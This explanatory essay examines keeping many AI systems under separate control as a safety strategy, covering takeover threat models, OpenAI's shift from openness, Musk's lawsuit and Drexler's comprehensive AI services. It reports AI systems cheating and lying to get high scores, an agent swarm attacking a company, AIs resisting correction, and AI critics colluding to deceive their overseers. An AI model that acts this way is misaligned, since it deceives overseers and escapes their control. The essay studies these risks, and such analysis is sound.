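# Preserving a plurality of AI systems as a safety strategy

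## What it means to keep AI plural, and how it could make AI safer

Preserving a plurality of AI systems is a strategy for making advanced AI safe by keeping several systems of comparable capability under separate control, so that no one system, company or government can dominate the rest. The idea draws on politics, where people have long relied on rival centers of power to restrain one another. A competing proposal is to have one careful project build the most powerful AI first and then stop anybody else from building a dangerous one. Supporters of plurality have pursued it through the free release of AI models, competition law and investment in defensive technology, among other routes. Critics doubt that plurality protects anyone, and some people who find it attractive doubt that it can last.

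The debate borrows two terms from international relations. A world is unipolar if one AI system, or whoever controls it, dominates, and multipolar if several systems or controllers hold comparable power. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralized AI, describes the extremes. In the unipolar extreme, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) operates under one global authority that keeps order through surveillance and enforcement. In the multipolar extreme, a great variety of AI agents, people and organizations cooperate through shared protocols and norms. Many arrangements fall between the two, such as a few rival national projects.

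The extreme unipolar case is usually called a singleton. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. That agency may be an AI, a dictator or an elected world government. A singleton could still contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does. So a world full of different AI assistants could still be a singleton if one authority could overrule them all.

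A decisive strategic advantage is a lead that lets its holder overpower all rivals combined and so become a singleton by force. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, so an AI could do terrible damage without ever being able to dominate.

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model how big a lead one AI needs to end up without rivals. The outcome depends on three durations: how long the leading AI needs to prepare an attack, how long a rival needs to prepare its defense, and how far the rival lags behind. The leader ends up alone if its attack time is shorter than the rival's lag and defense time combined. In one of their illustrations, the lag averages 60 units of time, the attack time 6 and the defense time 3, and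 a lone winner is almost certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defense time, the chance of a lone winner drops to about 0.3%. The model assumes that the leader wants to attack, so it doesn't address how likely that is.

An AI system's motives are misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) sees early signs of this in current models that cheat and lie to get high scores.

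### Four things that can be plural

People who speak of "many AIs" may mean many developers, models, controllers, or running copies. Developers are the organizations that train AI. Models are the trained systems, each with its own parameters (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the system behaves). Controllers are the people or bodies that decide what a system does and can switch it off. A single model can have a great many running copies at once.

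The numbers of developers, models and controllers can easily differ. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, can have one developer and thousands of controllers. If a government took charge of three rival companies, there would still be three developers and three models, but only one controller.

Of the ways to measure plurality, counting running copies is the most likely to mislead. A thousand copies of one model are not a plurality of systems, because they have the same parameters, so a flaw in one is a flaw in all. Input that makes one copy misbehave will probably make the others misbehave too. If one owner also controls them all, their number doesn't restrain anyone. For example, a swarm of poorly monitored agents under test at OpenAI attacked the AI startup Hugging Face in 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, and the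 size of the swarm did not prevent the attack.

### How plurality could protect people

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam contrasted two futures in a July 2026 essay. In his "Singleton" future, the most trustworthy builders are also the first to create a single ultra-powerful AI, and safety depends on their having designed it impeccably. In his "Plural" future, nearly everyone has access to powerful AI from many sources, and safety comes from empowering billions of people, from the resilience of decentralized systems, and from checks and balances. Naam expects accidents and malicious use in the Plural world but still prefers it.

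His "checks and balances" cover more than one mechanism, and each needs a different kind of plurality. The most direct is that rivals can stop a dangerous system. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on the same choice, compares this to how societies handle crime. They contain a fair number of criminals and sociopaths, yet the cooperative majority keeps them in check. Many well-behaved AIs might do the same to a rogue one, provided attack is not much easier than defense.

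It also depends on how well the well-behaved AIs work together. A blog post, *"Redundant" AI alignment*, presents a small model in which each AI has a capability score, and an AI that goes out of control escapes if its score exceeds the joint stopping power of the others. If the others cannot combine their efforts, the outcome depends only on whether the strongest AI goes out of control, and adding more AIs does not help. If their scores simply add up, extra AIs help a great deal. In between, the stopping power of M cooperating AIs is the sum of their scores multiplied by M^(−c), where c, between 0 and 1, measures how much collaboration reduces their combined power. A further factor, a, falls below 1 if escaping is easier than catching.

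If one of ten equally capable AIs goes rogue and c is 0.5, the other nine together have three times the stopping power of one AI. The post's middle guess for a, about 0.37, reduces that to about 1.1 times, so a rogue only about 10% more capable than each of its rivals would get away. Across the full range of guesses, if each AI has on average a 5% chance of going out of control, having 200 AIs of fairly similar capability lowers the risk of catastrophe to 1% or less. If their capabilities differ widely, a risk above 10% remains quite likely even with 200. The post starts from many instances of one AI, each looking after a different person, but the model draws each AI's capability independently, which fits separately built systems better than copies.

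Plurality could also keep one failure from affecting everyone, even if nobody intervenes. Bostrom points out that when a single state adopts a ruinous economic system, other states overtake it, some of its people leave, and better ideas filter in from outside. A singleton has no other states to correct it in these ways. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* makes a similar argument about AI. If the first very capable AI turns out badly, developers can study what went wrong and replace it, whereas the builders of a singleton have to get it right on the first attempt. This protection covers failures that stay where they happen, such as a corrupted model or a misgoverned country, but not ones that spread, such as an engineered pathogen.

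Keeping AI plural could also protect people from one another. An AI that does exactly what its owner wants is still dangerous if nobody else has anything like it. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, would rather pause frontier AI development altogether, but argues that coups and permanent dictatorship are less of a threat today because the most powerful person in the world has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful. Superintelligence could change that. The pseudonymous nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that its controllers can make it do what they intend. The exact figure deserves little trust because it comes from gut estimates, partly run through a simple model. The breakdown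 is more useful, with most of the risk involving a head of government and only about 8 points involving the leader of an AI company, mainly because a company has to get past its own government. If that is roughly right, the number of controllers is a much better measure of this danger than the number of companies.

Naam thinks history settles the case for plurality, or at least puts the burden of proof on anyone who would give it up. He argues that plural societies have proved resilient and that some of the worst catastrophes of the last century happened because too few people held too much power. I take this record seriously as the best evidence for his side, but it comes mostly from societies with courts and police.

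Citizens and firms in a liberal democracy compete under a government that none of them can overpower. This is closer to Bostrom's internally varied singleton than to a world of AIs with no authority above them. Relations between states, which also have no authority above them, have been more violent.

### The risks on each side

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists the fears about both worlds. Four concern a multipolar one:

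- the spread of biological and cyber weapons to many hands
- a constant risk that somebody attempts a takeover
- traps in which each party's self-interest leaves everyone worse off
- the loss of a passing chance for the United States to lock in Enlightenment values before China catches up

Seven concern a unipolar one:

- permanent lock-in of values that much of the world rejects
- institutional stagnation
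- an internal contest for power that favors the ruthless
- a single point of failure
- weaker testing, and so more exposure to deception by AI
- rivals who strike first to forestall a takeover
- the historical link between unipolar rule and totalitarianism

The count of seven against four doesn't show which kind of world is safer, and the essay concludes only that multipolar futures deserve more study. Two of the entries also belong elsewhere. The closing American window is a reason to hurry, and the danger of a first strike comes more from trying to reach a unipolar world than from living in one. Without those two, most of the multipolar list concerns misuse, instability and failures to cooperate, while most of the unipolar list concerns bad rule that nobody can undo.

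Critics object to nearly every version of the strategy on the grounds that more actors mean more dangerous ones and that plurality does not last. A reader replying to Naam made the first objection by asking him to imagine a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The objection has some recent support, since the Hindustan Times reports that AI systems from several labs have independently mounted cyberattacks on third parties. RAND's *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier* adds that millions of models and agents are already beyond effective control and can do together what no single model can. Competition may also make each actor worse if AIs that spend effort on helping people lose ground to AIs that spend everything on growth. Plurality might end if a leader whose AI speeds up its own research pulls away from the rest, and Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that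 a singleton will eventually form.

### Ten systems, and one shared flaw

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about plurality, because having more AI systems can make it more likely that at least one is misaligned but less likely that all of them are. Suppose ten AI systems exist, and each has a 10% chance of being misaligned, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are fine is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one is misaligned is about 65%. The chance that all ten are misaligned is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

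If one bad system is enough for disaster, what matters is the 65% chance that at least one of the ten is bad, and a single system with a 10% risk looks much safer. If one good system is enough to protect people, what matters is the one in ten billion chance that all ten are bad, and ten systems are far safer than one. Naam prefers plural AI, but when asked in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) what evidence would change his mind, he named a world in which an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk, which is the case where one bad system is enough.

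The truth may well lie between these extremes. If people stay safe as long as good systems outnumber bad ones, they are in danger only when half or more of the ten are misaligned. The chance of that is about 0.16%, still far below 10%.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider a more pessimistic case, where each system has only a 10% chance of being *aligned*. If a single system wins, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned. With a large population of systems, about a tenth would be on humanity's side, and people might also bargain for influence as members of a coalition. Even with ten systems, the chance of at least one ally is 65%. They tentatively judge the large population safer, but concede that persistent conflict among the AIs could harm humans as bystanders. If such conflict is likely enough, a single winner might be safer.

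This arithmetic assumes that the systems become misaligned independently of one another. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of a flaw that misaligns all of them, perhaps because their developers used similar data and training methods. The chance that all ten are misaligned then rises from one in ten billion to about 5%, and adding more systems cannot bring it below 5%.

| Number of systems | At least one misaligned, if independent | All misaligned, if independent | All misaligned, with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
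|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% | about 6% |
| 5 | 41% | 1 in 100,000 | about 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1 in 10 billion | about 5% |
| 50 | 99.5% | practically zero | about 5% |

Most of the benefit in the last column comes from adding the second system. Adding more systems after that provides almost no further benefit, while halving the chance of the shared flaw halves the remaining risk. Anyone who relies on one good system for protection should therefore care more about how different the systems are than about how many there are. The extent to which real systems share flaws is an empirical question.

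Similarity between systems does help if the worry is that even one of them will be misaligned. If ten systems each have an independent 10% risk of misalignment, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 65%. If 5 points of each system's 10% risk come from a shared flaw instead, that chance falls to about 45%, because the failures tend to happen together.

Proposals for keeping AI plural differ in four ways. They keep different things plural, which may be developers, models, controllers or only running copies. They also differ in how plurality is supposed to protect people, whether by letting rivals stop a dangerous system, containing a failure, or preventing anyone from controlling everyone else. They rest on different assumptions, for instance that systems have independent flaws or that defense keeps pace with attack. Finally, they face different obstacles, such as the cost of building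 frontier models, a government's wish for control, or a leader's growing head start.

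## OpenAI's founding plan of 2015: give AI to as many people as possible

OpenAI, now a leading developer of closed AI models, began as an attempt to keep AI plural. Its founders announced it on December 11, 2015, as a non-profit research company, with Elon Musk of Tesla and Sam Altman of the startup funder Y Combinator as co-chairs. OpenAI (2015) said AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The company would encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Funders committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

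The announcement circulated in two versions. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reposted it the same day with the words "as is possible safely" at the end of that sentence, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes it the same way. Other readers quoted the shorter wording that month, so the difference doesn't prove that OpenAI later deleted a safety condition. Still, the word "safely" would have let the founders stop distributing AI without breaking their promise.

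Altman's private emails to Musk show where the plan came from. In May 2015 he wrote that humanity would almost certainly not stop developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). A month later he proposed creating the first general AI and using it for individual empowerment, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest" (TechEmails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). The founders meant to build general AI before anyone else and then share it widely, so that many people would control AI even if only one organization developed it.

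Musk and Altman defended the idea that December to the technology journalist Steven Levy, who asked whether they would be empowering "Dr. Evil" along with everyone else. Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman answered that humans can contain Dr. Evil because most humans are good, and that "many, many AIs" would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He added that if a single AI were far more powerful than anything else, nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into Dr. Evil's hands.

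Altman's answer, like the later comparison of rogue AIs with criminals, works only if defense can keep up with attack. He also treats a bad owner and an AI that goes wrong by itself as the same kind of problem.

### The most careless developer sets the pace

The blogger Scott Alexander criticized the plan within a week, in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagines elites in 1920 who fear that the first country with an atomic bomb will rule the world. They find a design that anyone can build from car parts, but a slight mistake in building it blows up the hemisphere. To prevent a monopoly, they send the instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed.

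The story's conclusion depends on assuming a weapon that nobody can defend against, so Alexander still has to argue that AI might be like that. He starts by rejecting Levy's question, because asking who will use a superintelligence assumes that somebody can. He would be relieved if anyone, even Dr. Evil, had a usable level of control over the first one.

He therefore replaces Dr. Evil with a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as it takes to be confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because skipping the tests saves time. Dr. Good can win only an unfair race, in which the best researchers join the careful side. But if Dr. Good's team publishes its work, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on untested, so openness lets the most careless person in the world decide how fast AI moves.

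How much this matters depends on two conditions, one of which is speed. If AI passes slowly through human level, Alexander concedes, there will probably be many roughly equal AIs that people can adjust until they cooperate, and OpenAI's approach makes sense. In a "hard takeoff", AI goes from animal-level to far beyond human ability within weeks or so, which leaves no period in which everyone has an AI and uses it to restrain the others. His main evidence is evolution, which took about 20 million years to get from cows to hominids with spears but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. He adds that computers, unlike brains, don't have to fit through a birth canal. These points make a hard takeoff conceivable, but evolution's timetable is weak evidence about how fast engineers will improve machines.

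The other condition concerns how hard AI is to control. An AI with the wrong goal won't give it up merely because it understands that its makers wanted something else, and if it is more powerful than they are, it may resist being corrected. Developers may also learn little about a strong version by testing a weak one. If control is this hard, they would need a lot of time between learning how to build a superintelligence and running it, and Dr. Amoral's download takes that time away.

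Alexander then asks what monopoly OpenAI was trying to prevent. If one company slowly came to dominate AI, competitors could overtake it, as Apple and Google overtook Microsoft, or the government could break it up. A company could escape the government only by becoming stronger than the US military before anyone reacted, and Alexander doesn't want to give everybody AI that improves that fast. So he thinks concentration would be either slow enough for competitors or the government to deal with, or so fast that distributing AI would make matters worse.

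This argument is weakest where it relies on the government. He says little about the possibility that a government uses AI to escape its checks, although nonplus estimates that most of the risk of extreme power concentration comes from heads of government. He points out that the United States once had the only nuclear weapons and mostly failed to press its advantage, but that is a single case.

One reply, Hibbard's (2016) *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the first human-level AI will need large-scale computing resources. If so, a careless individual like Dr. Amoral couldn't build one just by downloading the code. The enormous cost of frontier training since then supports this argument, but it also weakens the case for OpenAI's plan, because free code gives little power to people who can't afford the computers.

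### Openness and the ability to pause

A lab can share some things and keep others secret, but Alexander treated openness as one choice. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, and noted that people working on AI safety disagreed. Bostrom gave the most thorough answer in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (*Global Policy*, 2017). He mostly uses "openness" to mean releasing all source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms.

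He expects openness to do good in the short run, because any number of people can use the same code at little extra cost, so sharing it spreads useful applications. In the medium run, a rule forcing everyone to share might reduce investment, since companies would profit less from new ideas. A single lab that chooses to be open probably speeds up progress, which he expects to do more good than harm.

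The long-run effect is different because openness makes the final stage of the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in computing power and data, so more of them reach the frontier together. Bostrom supposes that a control mechanism takes six months to design and test after the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a one-year lead can do this work and stay ahead, but one with a one-month lead has to skip it or let a less careful rival go first. The same dilemma arises if safety makes a system less effective, for instance if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

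Having more developers also makes it more likely that one will go ahead without safeguards, just as having more AI systems makes it more likely that one is misaligned. It is harder for many developers to agree to hold back, too.

Bostrom agrees with Musk that openness makes it less likely that one developer monopolizes the benefits of advanced AI, but he says this depends on what is scarce. If computing power is the bottleneck, influence over the future would roughly follow existing wealth and power, which are fairly widely spread. But if everyone shares the same ideas and only one insight is missing, a handful of people might find it, and they could use it at once if the necessary computers already exist. In that case, openness raises the chance that a small group gains control of the future.

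He is more skeptical of Altman's claim that many AIs would hold a bad one in check. Competition among modern humans did little to protect other hominid species. Labs that build on the same published code are also more likely to copy the same flaw, so openness may increase the number of systems while making them less independent. He also suggests that attack may be easier than defense. If an engineered microorganism is cheap to make but too expensive to protect against, each additional actor who can make one increases the chance that somebody releases it.

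Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques is almost unambiguously good, and that outsiders may help more with safety than with performance. Developers get frequent feedback on what their AI can do but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety.

Bostrom tentatively judges that, for anyone who gives future generations equal weight, open code and science have the important drawback of making it harder for a leader to pause, and that their political effects are probably negative as well. A lab could try to get the benefits without the drawbacks by starting open and closing later. Bostrom points out that a promise to share advanced AI could calm the race, because developers who expect to benefit even if they lose have less reason to cut corners, but that they have no such assurance if the lab can withdraw the promise at the critical moment.

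### From open to closed

OpenAI's leaders had privately settled on that course within about three weeks of the announcement. On January 2, 2016, research director Ilya Sutskever told Musk in an email that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer, according to InformationWeek's *OpenAI Claps Back at Musk Lawsuit, Releases Private Emails*. Musk replied "Yup". Willison (2024) quotes a longer passage, which is close to Alexander's argument. Sutskever wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware. He still thought sharing everything was right in the short and possibly medium term, to help with recruitment.

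Sutskever explained that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI. By June 2016, OpenAI's public mission similarly promised to distribute AI's "benefits" widely and evenly (OpenAI 2016). This is a much bigger change from the plan to give people AI than the wording suggests, because people who receive the benefits of somebody else's AI may be rich and healthy but control nothing that could stop Dr. Evil or OpenAI.

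Within two years of setting out to keep AI out of one person's hands, OpenAI's founders were arguing over whether one of them was about to control it. According to OpenAI (2024), which published the emails in March 2024 to answer a lawsuit from Musk, the founders realized in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. They discussed creating a for-profit company, and OpenAI says in a later timeline that Musk demanded majority equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that Sutskever and co-founder Greg Brockman objected that this gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with better-than-human abilities).

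Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018, after saying that OpenAI would certainly fail unless it merged into Tesla. In an email quoted by Gizmodo, he also put its chance of being relevant compared with Google at 0% without a dramatic change in execution and resources. OpenAI published those emails to defend itself, so the selection favors its side, though many more have since come out in court proceedings.

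In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter in which it promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power, which reflected the founders' original fear. The Charter also addressed Bostrom's worry about a race that leaves no time for safety. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. This commitment is nearly the reverse of plurality, since it would reduce the number of developers just when AI becomes most dangerous. It also leaves OpenAI to judge which rivals qualify.

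In March 2019 OpenAI created a company inside the non-profit that could pay investors a limited profit. Between 2019 and 2023 it also became less open about its models. In 2019 it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months, citing the risk of misuse. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only as an online service, so customers could use the model without having its parameters. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it kept even the model's size and training data secret, citing competition as well as safety.

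The need for capital was clearly a strong pressure toward consolidation, but Sutskever argued for closing before the founders recognized how much money they would need. The commitment to openness was therefore already weak when that pressure came, which complicates the usual account that money corrupted an open lab. This is also the history of one organization, and a lab with less expensive ambitions might have stayed open.

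OpenAI's retreat from openness also did not test Altman's claim that many AIs would restrain a few bad ones. OpenAI never openly released its most capable model once its models were powerful enough to make that a serious experiment. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model, without releasing the weights. The founders had wanted everyone to have comparable AI, but the open models were a step behind OpenAI's best.

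OpenAI did increase the number of AI developers, a form of plurality its founders hadn't emphasized. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an early critique, argued that OpenAI had made Google's DeepMind more dangerous by becoming a credible rival, and that its published results made it easier to create more rivals. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023.

### Musk's lawsuit

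In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, alleging that it had become "a closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) puts the suit at $150 billion. The case might have produced a ruling on whether the founding promises bound OpenAI. But on May 18, 2026, a nine-person jury in California unanimously found that Musk had brought his claims too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal analysis, jurors had to skip the remaining questions on the verdict form once they found the claims late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

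In the remaining litigation, Musk and xAI claim that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals by restricting OpenAI's investors from funding competitors and by making exclusive deals over technology and computing power. In June 2026 the judge doubted that these claims were viable, given the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for fuller arguments instead of dismissing them. She appointed a mediator in July. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) describes the California case as closed, but the filings that Mondaq cites show it continuing at least into August.

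In a separate Texas case, Musk's companies say that building ChatGPT into Apple's iPhone software shut out rivals such as their chatbot, Grok. Apple settled in September 2026. OpenAI denies that the arrangement is exclusive and has asked the court to rule in its favor without a trial. Unless the court agrees, a jury will hear the case on March 15, 2027.

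## Comprehensive AI services: many bounded systems instead of one agent

OpenAI's founders and their critics argued about who should have advanced AI, but both sides pictured it as a powerful general mind that its builder would either control or lose control of. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned that picture. He thinks that many AI systems, each doing a limited job, could together do anything people might ask of a superintelligence.

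Eric Drexler calls this model of many bounded systems comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Examples include translating a letter and planning a route for a self-driving car. As developers automate more tasks, services cover more of what people want done. The most important service is developing new services. If no existing system can do a job, a client can ask for one that can, so the collection is general even if no single system is.

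CAIS partly describes how companies were already developing AI in 2019 and partly recommends that they continue that way. It allows for agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals by acting over many steps. For example, an agent that drives a car from one address to another provides a service. Drexler objects to building a general agent that has open-ended goals and improves itself. He thinks people can get everything useful from AI without one.

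### How AI research speeds up without a self-improving system

Drexler thinks AI progress could accelerate as much as in the usual story of runaway AI without any system rewriting itself. In that story, a system makes itself smarter, becomes better at improving itself, and soon leaves everyone behind. But if AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate the tasks of AI research, such as inventing training methods, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of these requires a system that is good at everything. One program can search for designs while another trains the results and another tests them. Each helps developers produce better versions of the others, so the field speeds up even though no program changes after its release.

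This is possible because software can separate learning from competence. People learn as they work, but developers can train a model, freeze its parameters and release it. Drexler imagines a brilliant scientist who cannot form new long-term memories because of a drug. She would still solve hard problems, and we would still call her intelligent.

Developers also have a commercial reason to work this way. A company with many self-driving cars can pool their data, train an improved system centrally, and test it before deploying it. A car that rewrote its own software would learn only from its own trips, and nobody would have tested the result.

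Drexler's safety argument rests on each service aiming for a bounded result, with bounded resources, in a bounded time. A translation system takes in a text, computes for a while, returns a translation and stops. It may need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and human psychology to translate well, but having that knowledge doesn't give it a broader goal.

Bostrom argued that many different goals would lead an AI to protect itself, gather resources and make itself smarter, since these help with almost any goal. Drexler replies that this applies to goals about the indefinite future. A translation system that spent its computing time acquiring servers would translate more slowly, and developers who select for quality and efficiency would discard it if they noticed. But a system that devoted only a tiny share of its effort to other ends would perform almost as well, so competition for efficiency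 alone may not remove it.

### Designing a drug as a chain of services and as one agent

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares worried about giving a superintelligent system the task of curing cancer, because the instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. Drexler answers that biomedical research consists of many activities, which different systems could do. He wants people to keep strong control over investing money, experimenting on living subjects and treating patients. The table applies his idea to a hypothetical company that wants a new drug.

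| Stage | What services do | Who decides in the chain | What happens with a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a project | Compare diseases by cost and likely benefit | Directors choose a disease and set a budget | Directors give the agent a goal and a budget |
| Finding a target | Propose proteins for a drug to act on, and criticize the proposals | The research director picks one | The agent picks one |
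| Designing molecules | Propose and score candidates until the computing budget runs out | Chemists choose which to make | The agent chooses and orders the materials |
| Testing for harm | Predict side effects and run tests on cells | An ethics committee permits or refuses animal tests | The committee decides, using the agent's evidence |
| Testing in people | Draft a trial plan, and search it for flaws | Regulators approve the trial, and patients consent | The same people decide, using the agent's evidence |
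| Treating patients | Watch for unexpected side effects | Regulators approve the drug, and doctors prescribe it | The same people decide, using the agent's evidence |

The law requires the same later human decisions whether a single agent or a chain of systems designs the drug, but the evidence for those decisions comes from different sources. An ethics committee dealing with a single agent depends on it for the choice of target, the design of the molecule, the test results and the explanation of those results. If that agent has a lasting goal of getting a drug approved, leaving out a worrying result would serve the goal. In the chain, the system that predicts side effects had no part in the design, and its developers can train it purely to find problems.

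The chain is slower, though. If the design service needs an hour and the chemists need a week to review its output, nearly all of that stage is spent waiting for the chemists. An agent working around the clock could complete more than 150 rounds of design and simulated testing in the same week.

### Why one agent would find it harder to dominate

Drexler expects that someone will build a general, self-improving agent unless others prevent it, and he admits that advanced services would make such an agent easier to build. He thinks it would be less dangerous because the world would already be using services of comparable ability when it arrived.

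Drexler borrows Bostrom's definition of "superpowers", abilities such as hacking or strategic planning that could let an AI take over. An AI has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined ability of everyone else, so at most one AI can have any given superpower at a time. Drexler calls an ability that is enormous only by present standards a "supercapability". An AI that could break into every computer that exists today would have a supercapability, but whether it had a superpower would depend on what the defenders could do by then. In terms of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, widespread services shorten the rivals' lag and let them prepare their defense in advance.

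Drexler suggests that people use that time to run contests in which some AI systems invent attacks and others invent defenses, in simulations that deliberately favor the attackers. They could then deploy the best defenses with far more resources than an attacker could gather, and monitor the physical capabilities of anyone they don't trust. He considers this more realistic than building one benevolent AI to run the world, because people would never agree on its values and powerful governments might attack before anyone finished it.

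A large gap in the argument concerns who owns the services. Drexler acknowledges that if AI research accelerates steeply and the best tools are proprietary, one organization could pull far ahead of the rest. CAIS is compatible with a world of hundreds of developers or only one. A company that owned all the best services could dominate everyone else without building a dangerous agent.

Drexler's security plan is also in tension with plurality, because surveillance of every untrusted actor, backed by the means to stop them, comes close to Bostrom's singleton. He wants the security services to be impartial and purely defensive, but he leaves open who would run them and how different legal systems could coexist under them.

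### Setting AI systems to check one another

If people need a superintelligent system's advice but can't trust any such system, they could ask several and have them criticize one another's answers. The systems might collude to deceive the people who consult them, but Drexler thinks collusion is fragile, and he lists conditions that make it easier or harder.

| Condition | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | What developers can do |
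|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | There are few | There are many | Ask several systems for competing answers |
| Defectors | The plan works without full participation | One defector ruins it | Use many critics, any of which can expose a bad answer |
| Similarity | Systems share histories and goals | Histories differ and goals conflict | Train some systems to propose and others to find fault |
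| Repetition | Systems meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each decision is separate and mostly hidden | Use fixed systems with no memory of earlier problems |
| Shared knowledge | All of them know these circumstances | They lack much of this knowledge | Give each system only what its task requires |

Having several critics helps more when they miss different things. Suppose each of five critics has a 60% chance of noticing a dangerous flaw in a proposal. If they succeed or fail independently, the flaw gets past all five only about 1% of the time. If they are copies of one model that all miss the same things, it gets past them about 40% of the time, the same as with a single critic.

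Some people worry that superintelligent systems could collude without communicating, because each could work out that others like it exist and reason its way to the same plan. Drexler replies that systems this clever would also work out that others *unlike* them exist, including critics with opposing goals, and would see that a conspiracy was risky. This is a good reply if the critics really are different, but it also assumes that developers can control what information each system receives.

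It is harder to decide what to do once a critic has raised an alarm. A critic rewarded for finding faults will report some that aren't there. If no person fully understands the proposed design, the people in charge may be unable to tell whether the critic or the proposer is right. In the drug example, they can settle many disputes with a laboratory test, but there may be no such test for a disputed military plan or economic policy until it's too late.

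### Do agents beat services?

The writer Gwern Branwen has argued that agents outcompete tools. A company that waits for a manager to approve every step will move more slowly than a rival that lets its AI act, and customers may not pay extra for the manager. Drexler agrees that speed can force people to hand over control of what he calls tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares within milliseconds. For strategic decisions, he thinks quality matters more than speed. An AI that could make an excellent decision could also offer several excellent options, and a person could choose among them, quickly if necessary. He also expects senior people to keep their authority, because handing over higher-level decisions brings growing risks and shrinking benefits unless they are highly confident that the AI's choices will match human preferences.

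This reply works for generals and company directors, but most decisions at work fall between split-second reactions and grand strategy. Somebody has to choose which experiment to repeat, which supplier to trust or which part of a program to rewrite. Each choice seems too small for a meeting, but together they determine most of what happens. A director who approves one of three plans keeps some authority, but much less than the chain of decisions in the table would give.

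Competition probably favors agents more strongly in some fields than in others. Drug trials in people take years, so a week of human review adds little delay at that stage. In software, where a test may take seconds, a week of review could take up nearly all of a project's schedule.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, raised a different objection, that integrated systems outperform ones assembled from separate services. Each service passes its work to the next through a summary, and summaries leave things out. An agent that designed a molecule and watched it fail may know something useful for the next design that no standard report would mention. Drexler replies that an integrated system still has to perform all the same functions, so combining them hides the complexity without removing it. A chain of services also makes it easier to find out which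 part failed. He adds that some services can coordinate others, so a user may see one assistant where many systems are at work.

Another objection is that AI development since 2019 has favored a few very general models over many specialized ones. Drexler revisited his ideas in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He thought they still described how people organize and use AI, but admitted that he had not anticipated anything like language models. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, whereas one language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this weakened his argument about complexity significantly, though not decisively, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

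Drexler also saw an advantage in general models, because developers can adapt them to narrow jobs through further training or instructions. But he knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than an equally capable arrangement of task-focused systems. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin similarly prefers AI that remains a tool. Drexler expected the greatest threat to come from people who use AI recklessly, maliciously or to gain power, which no arrangement of services would prevent.

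### Many services, one model

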